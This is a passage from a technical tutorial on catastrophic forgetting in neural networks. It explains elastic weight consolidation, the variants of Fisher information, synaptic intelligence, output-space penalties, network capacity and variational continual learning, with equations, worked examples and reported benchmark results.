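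When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of all the old facts declined slowly. When the answers came only from list 2, the network at first still recalled most of the old facts with list 2 answers. Recall of those with list 1 answers went through three phases, which Palit and colleagues call collapse, recovery and erosion. In a transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, it fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93% as the network learned the new facts, and then gradually fell to 75%. In a simpler transformer without those layers, it fell to 12%. Even then, the network ranked the correct answer first among the list 1 answers for 86% of the facts, so recall failed mainly because the network favoured list 2 answers.

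Unlike the networks of De Lange and colleagues, this one recovered without any stored examples. To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a minimal associative memory, a two-layer network that maps a key (who or what the fact is about) to a value (the answer). The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a part that all keys share, $e_i$ is a random part unique to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. In the biographies, the shared part comes from the common wording of sentences such as "The hometown of … is …". The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales the state to a fixed length, and the second layer scores the answers.

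This small model shows the same three phases if its keys have a shared part, the new answers are concentrated in one half of the vocabulary, and it uses normalisation. If the keys share less, or the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, only gradual forgetting remains. Without normalisation, recall of the old facts collapses and never recovers.

The collapse happens because the keys overlap. A gradient step on a new fact also moves the hidden state of an old fact, in proportion to the dot product of their keys, which is about $\alpha$ for every pair. At first the network spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves of the answers, while all the correct answers lie in one half. The errors therefore push every hidden state in the same direction. This shift raises the scores of the new half for all facts, so its answers outscore the old answers from the other half.

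Normalisation brings the recovery, because a fixed length forces the shift and the fact-specific part of each state to compete for room. If $s$ is the size of the shift and $\sigma$ the size of the fact-specific part, then approximately

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden units. The quantity $\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current guesses, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. At the start $\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ is positive and sets the shift going, but it soon falls to about zero. Meanwhile $\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is negative, because the network is confidently wrong about the new people, and the shift keeps growing. Once the network has learned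 the new facts individually, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ turns positive and the shift shrinks. Erosion has a separate cause. Each old state also drifts a little towards the answers of new facts with similar keys, and nothing reverses that drift.

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation in the transformer by removing the common shift. For each attribute, they averaged the change in the answer scores over the old facts and subtracted the average from every fact's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. In the minimal model, the same subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 17% to 100%.

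Removing the shift doesn't stop the erosion. Blocking the shared direction throughout training of the minimal model prevented the collapse, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Replay had a similar limit. Rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the low point in recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

The last experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, and 422 facts, 87% of which it recalled correctly at the start. After 80 steps of training on invented people, it recalled 28%. Palit and colleagues then removed the strongest single component (the top singular direction) of the change in each weight matrix since the start. Recall rose to 77%, while removing a random component of the same size left it at 28%. The edit needs only the old and new weights, not the old data, but it can also remove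 new learning. After 400 steps, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 38% to 70% and lowered recall of the new ones from 90% to 40%.

Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new facts were arbitrary. In a second run, the model learned the manufacturers of real products, and recall kept falling. A product's name hints at its maker, so the shared direction stayed useful and training never removed it. This explanation is less well supported than the results on the small networks, because the two sets of facts differ in other ways and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

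### Matching the symptom to a remedy

Several causes can act at once, as collapse and erosion do, so it makes sense to run more than one test before choosing a remedy. Anyone who must delete old training data should keep a small labelled test set if the rules allow it, because nearly all of these symptoms are invisible without one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Updates for the new task have a negative dot product with the direction that would improve the old one | Interference in shared weights | Penalise changes to important weights, or remove the conflicting part of each update |
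| Even joint training does poorly on one of the tasks | Too little capacity | A larger network, or separate parts for each task |
| Forgetting shrinks at a lower learning rate, for the same loss on the new task | Steps that move the features too far | A lower learning rate and more steps, or replay |
| A probe on the frozen features does well but the network's own output fails | An output layer that no longer fits the features | Retrain the output layer on a few old examples |
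| The correct answer ranks first among the old answers, but new answers outrank it | A common shift towards the new answers | Correct the scores, remove the shift from the weights, or replay a few old examples |
| Brief retraining, or a different prompt, also restores old examples outside the retraining set | Lost access to stored knowledge | Retrain briefly on old examples; next time, freeze the lower layers |
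| Probes fail too, and retraining helps only on the examples it includes | Erased knowledge | Relearn from old data; next time, use replay or penalise changes to old outputs |

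## Penalising changes to important weights or to old outputs

Someone who has to discard a task's data can still record how much the task depends on each weight. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind, stores each weight's value at the end of the old task and a score for its importance to that task. During training on the next task, a penalty pulls each weight towards its old value, more strongly for important weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and compared the penalty to a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

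### From the old loss to a penalty

Suppose a network has finished training on task A with weights $\theta^*$, and task B comes next. Joint training would minimise $L_A + L_B$, but nobody can compute $L_A$ without A's data. Near $\theta^*$, a second-order expansion approximates it:

$$L_A(\theta) \approx L_A(\theta^*) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $\delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_i^*$ is the change in weight $i$, and $g_i$ and $H_{ij}$ are the first and second derivatives of $L_A$ at $\theta^*$.

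EWC simplifies this expression considerably. Training on A ended close to a minimum, where the gradient is about zero, so the $g_i$ terms go. All products of two different weights go too, because a network with a million weights has half a trillion such pairs. Each remaining $H_{ii}$ gives way to the weight's Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how strongly the output probabilities change when the weight changes. Near a minimum the two are about equal, but the Fisher information needs only first derivatives and can't be negative. (A negative score would reward the network for moving the weight away.) The constant has no effect on training, so what remains is

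$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. If both losses are averages over examples, $\lambda = 1$ gives the two tasks equal weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same formula by approximating Bayesian updating, with the penalty acting as the prior for task B.

In practice, the method has four steps:

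1. Train on task A as usual.
2. Go through A's training data once more, without updating the weights, and compute $F_i$ for every weight.
3. Store $\theta^*$ and $F$, and discard the data.
4. Train on task B with the penalty added to the loss.

An example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows what the importance scores do. The old loss is $\frac{1}{2}[10(a-1)^2 + 0.1\,b^2]$ and the new loss is $\frac{1}{2}[a^2 + (b-2)^2]$. After the old task, the weights are (1, 0) and their importance scores are 10 and 0.1. The new loss is lowest at (0, 2).

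| Penalty on the new task | $a$ | $b$ | Old loss | New loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.50 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 0.13 | 1.57 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Uniform, 5.05 on both weights | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.74 | 1.88 |

With $\lambda = 1$, EWC holds $a$ near its old value and lets $b$ go almost all the way to 2. The uniform penalty uses the average of the two importance scores, so it holds the unimportant weight as firmly as the important one, and the new loss ends up four times as high as with EWC. EWC also reaches the same weights as joint training, but only because this old loss is quadratic and contains no product of $a$ and $b$, neither of which holds for real networks.

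Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on Permuted MNIST. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. With a uniform penalty, it remembered much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned new tasks while retaining the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work under its original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed on permuted and rotated digits that a network trained with EWC forgets much less than one trained plainly, but learns new tasks slightly less well.

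Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). With plain training, the total over ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks. Besides the EWC penalty, the network had help from game-specific parameters in every layer and a separate short-term store of recent play for each game.

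"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" investigated why EWC fell short by training a network on one game and adding random noise to its weights. Noise that spared the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the importance scores are informative. But noise confined to the directions that the Fisher information rates as irrelevant, which should have done nothing, did as much harm as the noise that spared the important weights. EWC was treating some weights that mattered as free to move.

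### Computing the Fisher information

The formula for the importance score leaves room for interpretation. The exact version, for a classifier, is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

with an outer average over the $N$ old images and an inner sum over every label the network could have given. The inner sum uses the network's own probabilities and ignores the correct label. It is expensive, because every image needs a separate gradient for every label, so programmers take shortcuts.

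van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the versions in common use. The table lists them with an invented case, in which a two-label classifier gives the correct label 99% and the weight in question sets that label's score directly. The gradient of the log probability is then 0.01 for the correct label and −0.99 for the other one. The accuracies and total training times are van de Ven's averages over 30 runs on CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes with a separate head for each.

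| Version | For each old image | Score in the 99% case | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Squares the gradient for every label and weights by the predicted probabilities | 0.0099 | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | Does the same for a random sample of the images | 0.0099 | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled | Draws one label from the network's predictions | 0.0001, but 0.98 one time in 100 | 83.8% | 817 s |
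| Empirical | Uses only the correct label | 0.0001 | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Batched | Adds up the gradients of a whole batch for the correct labels, then squares | Depends on the rest of the batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | | | 69.5% | 627 s |

The batched version exists because the PyTorch library normally returns one combined gradient per batch. Squaring this combined gradient lets gradients of opposite sign cancel. If two images have gradients of 3 and −1, the average of their squares is 5, but the square of their average is 1. According to van de Ven, the popular continual learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL both use this version, so it is probably the most common one in published research.

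All the versions beat training without a penalty by a wide margin, and the exact ones scored one or two points higher than the others. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the order isn't certain. On Split MNIST every version reached about 99%, against 85% with no penalty. The versions worked at very different ranges of $\lambda$, and the batched version needed values orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Van de Ven advises against copying $\lambda$ from another paper. To save time, he would rather compute the exact version on fewer images than use an approximation on all of them.

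Five hundred clean photographs may be enough to estimate the empirical Fisher, but noisy data need more samples. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which studies emotion recognition from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, argues that noise dominates the empirical Fisher when there are few samples. Weights that respond to the noise then get high importance scores and can crowd out the weights that matter.

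Another shortcut avoids the extra pass by using the running average of each weight's squared gradient that the optimiser Adam already keeps. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used that average as the importance score in *Fishers for Free?*. Computing the usual empirical Fisher for EWC took them about 1,250 seconds, while reading the stored average took less than one. They write that the substitute did slightly better than the Fisher, but in their table of follow-up experiments it is slightly behind on all three benchmarks, with 98.6% against 99.6% on Split MNIST, 94.5% against 94.6% on Permuted MNIST and 75.3% against 76.0% on Split CIFAR-100.

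Adam's average needs a different $\lambda$ from the Fisher because Adam averages the gradient over a batch before squaring it, which puts the values on a different scale. Li and colleagues suggest starting from the usual $\lambda$ multiplied by the number of examples used to compute the original Fisher, and searching around that value. With the unadjusted $\lambda$, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell to 61.5%, about what van de Ven and colleagues got on that benchmark from plain sequential training. Adam's average is also available only if whoever trained the network saved it, and Li and colleagues note that people who publish models rarely do.

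### Why well-learned examples can count for nothing

In the table's invented case, the empirical score is 99 times smaller than the exact one, and at 99.9% confidence it would be 999 times smaller. EWC computes its scores at the end of training, when a network is confident about most of its training images, so the empirical version gives the best-learned images almost no protection.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes an extreme case. Its importance scores, the squared gradients of the training loss, were so close to zero after convergence that the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The paper instead computed the scores at the tenth epoch (pass through the data), while the gradients were still large. This strengthens the penalty, but the scores then describe a network that hasn't finished learning.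 The exact Fisher information wouldn't have vanished, because for a squared-error loss it depends on how strongly the outputs respond to a weight, not on how large the remaining errors are.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose reversing the sign of all label scores when computing importance. In the invented case, the 99% probability becomes 1%, the size of the gradient becomes 0.99, and the importance score rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. The new score is no longer a Fisher information, but it is large wherever the network is confidently right.

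They tested it without stored data on Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, in the class-incremental setting, where weight penalties generally do badly. When the network learned 100 classes first and then five groups of 20, final accuracy was 9.7% with EWC and 38.2% with their version. When the 200 classes came in five equal groups, EWC reached 20.2% and their version 28.7%. Their experiments used PyCIL, whose EWC code van de Ven lists among the batched implementations, and they didn't compare their method with the exact Fisher, so some of the gain may come from fixing a crude baseline.

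Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of its error at the output, plus a small constant. For the invented classifier, the result is about 0.5 at almost any confidence, until the error is so small that the constant dominates the denominator. The correction also limits the influence of wrong labels. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small two-class dataset, the flipped examples made up 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under the corrected version.

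The gains in accuracy were smaller than that suggests. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, Wiest chose $\lambda$ on validation data and found an improvement of 2.0 points over the empirical Fisher (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a sequence of language tasks there was no clear difference. Wiest's broader comparison, which reports the best setting for each method, found mixed results for sign reversal. It scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below ordinary EWC's 59.8%, but 30.8% on an image segmentation benchmark, where EWC scored 9.5%. Nobody has yet shown that one correction works best everywhere, but the exact Fisher on a few hundred examples is a sensible starting point.

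### Several old tasks and the size of the penalty

With three or more tasks, EWC can keep a separate penalty for each old task or merge them. Separate penalties require storing another set of weights and scores for every task, as *SLE-FNO* (2026) points out. They can also count the first task twice. Suppose task A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 10(a-1)^2$ and task B the loss $\frac{1}{2}a^2$. After both, EWC with $\lambda = 1$ ends at $a = 0.91$, which minimises the sum of the two losses. If the third task starts with one penalty of strength 10 around 1 and another of strength 1 around 0.91, together they pull towards 0.99, because the value 0.91 already reflected task A. A single penalty of strength 11 around 0.91 weights both tasks correctly. Van de Ven uses this merged version, which he credits to a 2018 note by Ferenc Huszár.

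Many implementations replace the sum with a running average, so that old scores fade. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, multiply the accumulated scores by 0.9 after each task and add 0.1 times the new ones. After ten more tasks, the first task's scores have shrunk to about a third. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), on learning to control simulated robots, recomputes the scores every 10,000 steps, so the method needs no signal when the task changes.

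All these choices change the scale of $F$, and so the right $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari. The robot study tried values from 12 to 175 and settled on 25. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500 for permuted digits, 2,000 for rotated ones and 5,000 for pairs of digits. These values are of little use in other code. The only way to find a good value is to try several across many orders of magnitude, preferably on a substitute dataset, for the reasons Cha and Cho give, and to measure accuracy on both the old and new tasks. In the example with $a$ and $b$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cut the old loss but more than doubled the new one.

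### Importance collected during training

Synaptic intelligence (SI) gathers its scores while the network is still learning the old task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced it in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*. For a small update, each weight's share of the change in the loss is roughly its gradient times its own movement, and SI adds up these shares over the whole course of training:

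$$\omega_k = -\sum_{\text{steps}} g_k\,\Delta\theta_k$$

The minus sign makes $\omega_k$ positive for a weight whose movement lowered the loss. At the end of the task, SI divides by the square of the total distance that the weight moved, $\Delta_k$, and adds the result to the scores from earlier tasks:

$$\Omega_k = \sum_{\text{tasks}} \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty on the next task is $c\sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2$, where $c$ corresponds to $\lambda$.

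Suppose training on the old task in the earlier example starts at $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and takes very small steps. Moving $a$ by 1 lowers the loss by 5, and moving $b$ by 1 lowers it by 0.05. The scores are 5 and 0.05, and with $c = 1$ the penalty is $5(a-1)^2 + 0.05\,b^2$, which equals the old loss. Zenke and colleagues prove that SI recovers the curvature in this way when the loss is quadratic and has no products of different weights.

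Training on random batches makes the gradients noisy, which tends to inflate $\omega_k$, so Zenke and colleagues usually set $c$ below 1. Individual sums can also be negative, and *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) sets those to zero.

SI needs no extra pass over the data, and unlike the exact Fisher, its computation doesn't grow with the number of labels. However, it has to run from the first step of the old task, so it can't protect a network that somebody else has already trained. The constant $\xi$ can also make SI underestimate the importance of weights that barely move. If a weight had a good value before the task began, its $\omega_k$ and $\Delta_k$ are both close to zero, so $\xi$ dominates the denominator and the score is near zero however much the task depends on that weight. In Liu and Chang's test with 100 initial classes, SI ended at 7.5%, slightly below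 EWC.

Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures a weight's importance by how much the size of the network's output changes when the weight changes. This measure needs no labels and doesn't fade as predictions become confident. In the same test, MAS reached 25.5%, well above EWC. Liu and Chang found that MAS also assigns high importance to weights that contribute to large negative label scores, which hardly affect the probabilities, and so restricts changes to weights that the next task could use.

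### Weights that work together

Both EWC and SI keep one number per weight and ignore how weights combine. The two-weight model from the start, in which the first task needs $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and the second needs $w_1 = 3$, shows what this costs. After the first task the weights are (1, 1), and both have an importance of 1. EWC penalises any change in either weight. On the second task $w_2$ stays at 1, as it did without a penalty, and $w_1$ settles at

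$$w_1 = \frac{3 + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are (2, 1), and each task's output is wrong by 1. Increasing $\lambda$ moves error from the first task to the second, and decreasing it does the opposite, but the two errors always add up to 2, so no value of $\lambda$ gives the shared solution, (3, −1).

The full second-order expansion includes the product term, so the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2$, which is zero whenever the two changes cancel. Gradient descent then finds the solution for any positive $\lambda$, raising $w_1$ to 3 and lowering $w_2$ to −1.

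Storing all the products is infeasible for a real network. The small network that Li and colleagues used for Split MNIST has 478,410 weights, so its full matrix would have 229 billion entries. A compromise keeps some structure within each layer and ignores products between layers. Van de Ven points to an extension of EWC of this type by Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber.

### Penalising changes in the outputs

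The old task needs certain outputs, and many combinations of weights can produce them. A penalty can therefore act on the outputs and leave the weights free to move together. Wiest shows that EWC is already a rough version of this. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on old example $n$, a change $\delta$ in the weights alters that loss by about $g_n \cdot \delta$. Asking every old example's loss to stay the same, and penalising the squared change, gives

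$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_n (g_n\cdot\delta)^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\delta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\Big)\delta$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, and its diagonal gives the scores in the usual EWC penalty. These scores vanish when the network is confident because a small change in the weights then hardly affects the loss. Keeping the loss constant to first order therefore barely constrains the weights.

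Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem's 2016 method, learning without forgetting, directly penalises changes in the network's outputs and stores no old data. It keeps a copy of the network from before the new task. For each new image, the copy makes predictions for the old task, and the penalty grows as the current network's predictions for that task move away from the copy's. Zenke and colleagues point out that this requires an extra pass through the old network for every new example.

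The method also checks the old outputs only on new images. In the two-weight model, let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The first task requires an output of 2 on the input (1, 1), and the second requires 3 on the input (1, 0). Comparing old and new outputs on (1, 0) limits the change in $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so with equal weights on the two terms, training ends at (2, 1), as it does with EWC. Separate heads for the two tasks would remove the direct conflict, but the method would still not check outputs on inputs that look unlike the new ones.

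Comparing the outputs on the old input (1, 1) instead gives the penalty $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and training reaches (3, −1). One stored input, without its label, gives the same result as the full matrix. Function-space methods penalise changes in outputs in this way. FROMP (functional regularisation of the memorable past), for example, does so on a small set of stored old examples. Someone who is not allowed to keep old data cannot use it, since the inputs are usually the sensitive part. Public or artificially generated inputs could replace the old ones, but the protection then depends on how similar they are.

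### A penalty that holds only near the old weights

The full matrix solves the two-weight model exactly because the old loss there is quadratic everywhere, but it doesn't make EWC exact in general. A classifier's loss is flat where the network is confident and steep where it is wrong. If the gap between the two label scores in the invented 99% classifier is a single weight, that weight is 4.6 at 99% confidence, and its exact Fisher information is 0.0099.

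| Gap between the scores | Probability of the correct label | EWC penalty at $\lambda = 1$ | Actual rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| −4.6 | 1% | 0.42 | 4.6 |

The damage is almost seven times the penalty by the time the network is guessing, and eleven times the penalty once it is confidently wrong. A larger $\lambda$ compensates but also restricts small, harmless changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues themselves call EWC's reliance on one point a significant weakness. Wiest's correction shares it, because it also computes importance only once, at $\theta^*$, and so misses changes in a weight's role as the other weights move. Averaging over all old examples also understates the importance of weights that matter a great deal for only a few of them.

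Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected the network to stay close to $\theta^*$ because a network with far more weights than it needs has many solutions to task B, and one of them probably lies near the solution to task A. Each new task leaves fewer solutions available for later tasks.

### When a fixed network fills up

Raghunathan and colleagues work out how fast this happens in a model that Kirkpatrick and colleagues also analysed. Each task is to match a single random input pattern to a random output. The network has one hidden layer of $M$ units with fixed random connections, and training changes only its output weights.

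Each task adds $1/M$ on average to the importance of every output weight, so after $t$ tasks the penalty on changing any of them has strength $t/M$. If $x$ is the vector of hidden activations, scaled to length 1, and $y$ the target, the weights that minimise the new error plus the penalty are

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \frac{y - W_{\text{old}}\cdot x}{1 + t/M}\;x$$

The penalty reduces the fraction of the error that a single update corrects from 1 to $1/(1 + t/M)$. In a layer of 100 units, the fraction is a half after 100 tasks and a tenth after 900. For large $t$ it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so a network has to be large enough from the start to learn a long sequence of tasks.

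This law assumes that the scores keep adding up. In their experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues use a running average, which has an upper limit. With it, the network in this model would stay able to learn, but the earliest patterns would fade. Random patterns are also the worst case, because they share no structure that the weights could reuse. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of pairs of permuted-digit tasks and found that the network used largely different weights near the input and shared more of them near the output.

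Network size mattered when tasks shared little. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with EWC on ten permuted-digit tasks with one shared head, and final accuracy was 44.0% with 12,700 weights, 60.3% with 25,400 and 76.0% with 50,800. On pairs of digits, which share strokes and loops, the same three sizes reached 71.6%, 72.8% and 70.0%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with features from a frozen pretrained network, going from 82,000 weights to 1.5 million made no difference, so extra capacity evidently can't make up for a penalty that protects the wrong weights.

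NORACL, the method of Raghunathan and colleagues, adds units to a layer when the existing ones all respond differently to the data, leaving none spare, and when their importance scores are high compared with the past. The new units start with zero importance and no effect on the output, so they can learn freely without disturbing the old tasks. On ten permuted-digit tasks, the network grew to 47,600 weights and reached 79.9% accuracy, better than the largest fixed network. After 50 tasks its accuracy was about 48%, still ahead of a fixed network that had the same final size from the start. Growth breaks the usual rule in regularisation that the network's size stays fixed, but in a deployed system a few thousand extra weights may be easier to accept than a store of old data.

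## Carrying a distribution over the weights from task to task

EWC reduces an old task to one set of weights and an importance score for each weight. A Bayesian method carries forward a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights given all the data so far. The coin example in the first section did this with only two possibilities, fair and bent.

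### The posterior becomes the next prior

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, $p(\theta)$ for the prior, and $p(D_t \mid \theta)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in dataset $D_t$. Once the weights are fixed, one dataset has no bearing on the probability of another, so these probabilities multiply:

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_t) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D_1 \mid \theta)\cdots p(D_t \mid \theta)$$

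All the factors except the last make up the posterior after task $t-1$. This gives the recursion

$$p(\theta \mid D_{1:t}) \propto p(\theta \mid D_{1:t-1})\;p(D_t \mid \theta)$$

The old datasets enter the right-hand side only through the old posterior, so someone who could store that posterior exactly could delete the datasets without losing anything. The order of the tasks wouldn't matter either, because the product is the same in any order. To classify a new image, the network would average its predictions over all settings of the weights, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability.

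The posterior can be calculated exactly for the two-weight model, in which the first task needs $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and the second needs $w_1 = 3$. Assume that each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the noise in the targets has a standard deviation of 1. After the first task, the posterior is a long ridge along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, with a standard deviation of 10 along the line and 0.7 across it. Multiplying this posterior by the likelihood of the second task's target moves its centre to (2.96, −0.95), close to the shared solution (3, −1), whereas EWC ended at (2, 1).

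No such calculation is possible for a neural network. Even if each weight could take only two values, the 478,410-weight network that Li and colleagues used for Split MNIST would have $2^{478{,}410}$ settings. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the practical alternative, which is to replace the posterior after each task with a simpler distribution $q_t$ and use that as the next prior. Any error in $q_t$ passes into all later tasks, and the data that could correct it are gone.

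### EWC as a Gaussian approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces a posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, uses it to derive EWC. Training on task A finds the peak $\theta^*$, where the gradient is zero. The curvature of the negative log posterior at that point is roughly $N_A F + \lambda_{\text{prior}}$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples, $F$ the Fisher information and $\lambda_{\text{prior}}$ the curvature of the initial prior. Ignoring products of different weights and adding task B's data gives

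$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) \approx -\log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(N_A F_i + \lambda_{\text{prior}}\right)(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 + \text{constant}$$

Dropping $\lambda_{\text{prior}}$ and replacing $N_A$ with an adjustable strength $\lambda$ turns this into the EWC loss. Each weight effectively has a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/(N_A F_i)$, so a high importance score means the old data constrained the weight's value tightly.

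The derivation also fixes the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, at $N_A/N_B$ if both losses are averages over examples, which gives 1 for tasks of equal size. But Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020) note in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* that EWC usually works best with values from 10 to 1,000. One likely reason is that a classifier's true loss can rise several times faster than the quadratic penalty once the weights move away from the old solution.

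### One penalty or several

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár instead applied the Laplace approximation a second time. After task B, the posterior peaks at $\theta_B^*$, where training ended. The penalty for A has the same curvature everywhere, so its curvature adds to that of B's loss. This gives a single penalty centred on $\theta_B^*$ with strength $\lambda_A F_A + \lambda_B F_B$.

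Keeping a separate penalty around $\theta_A^*$ as well would count A's data twice. In the coin example, counting Monday's two heads twice would raise the probability that the coin is bent from 69% to 84%. Over a long sequence of tasks, this double counting favours the earliest ones. Huszár adds that a search over $\lambda$ can hide the bias by giving later tasks larger values of $\lambda$.

Separate penalties are still possible if their centres are corrected. In the previous section's example, task A had a penalty of strength 10 around 1, and training on A and B ended at 0.91. With Huszár's formula, B's penalty has strength 1 around 0, and the two add up to a penalty of strength 11 around 0.91. Keeping the penalties separate also makes it possible to drop A's penalty and train on its data directly if the data become available again.

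Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied to Huszár in 2018, describing their penalty as "empirically valid" in the title of their note. Nguyen and colleagues compared EWC with a single-penalty version and found EWC slightly more accurate on permuted digits (84% against 82%) and split digits (63.1% against 61.2%). The single-penalty version also differed in keeping the initial prior, so the number of penalties may not fully explain the gap. Huszár is right about the mathematics, and the single penalty needs less storage.

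### Variational continual learning

Variational continual learning (VCL), the method of Nguyen and colleagues, also uses a Gaussian for each weight. The Laplace approximation finds the best weights and then measures the curvature at that point, whereas VCL trains the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every weight directly, which doubles the number of parameters to learn.

The aim is to make $q_t$ as close as possible to the old distribution multiplied by the probability of the new data. VCL measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Writing out the logarithms splits the divergence into two useful terms and a constant that training can ignore. The loss for task $t$ is

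$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\left[-\log p(D_t \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

The expected loss on the new data pulls the distribution towards weights that solve the new task, and the KL term holds it near the old distribution. Training goes as follows:

1. Before the first task, give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each batch of images, draw a random value for each weight, $\theta_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random number from a standard Gaussian.
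3. Compute the loss with these values. The gradient for $\mu_i$ is the weight's ordinary gradient, and the gradient for $\sigma_i$ is the same number times $\varepsilon_i$.
4. Add the gradient of the KL term, which has an exact formula, and update $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$.
5. After the task, store all the means and standard deviations, discard the data and use the stored values as the next prior.

When tasks have separate heads, each new head starts from the original prior and trains only on its own task, while every task updates the shared layers. At test time, the network averages its predictions over several random draws of the weights.

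VCL learns how important each weight is during training, without a separate pass. If changing a weight would harm the predictions, random draws far from its mean raise the loss, and training shrinks its standard deviation. If the weight hardly matters, the KL term keeps its standard deviation near that of the prior.

### What it costs to move one weight

For a single weight, the KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + (\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

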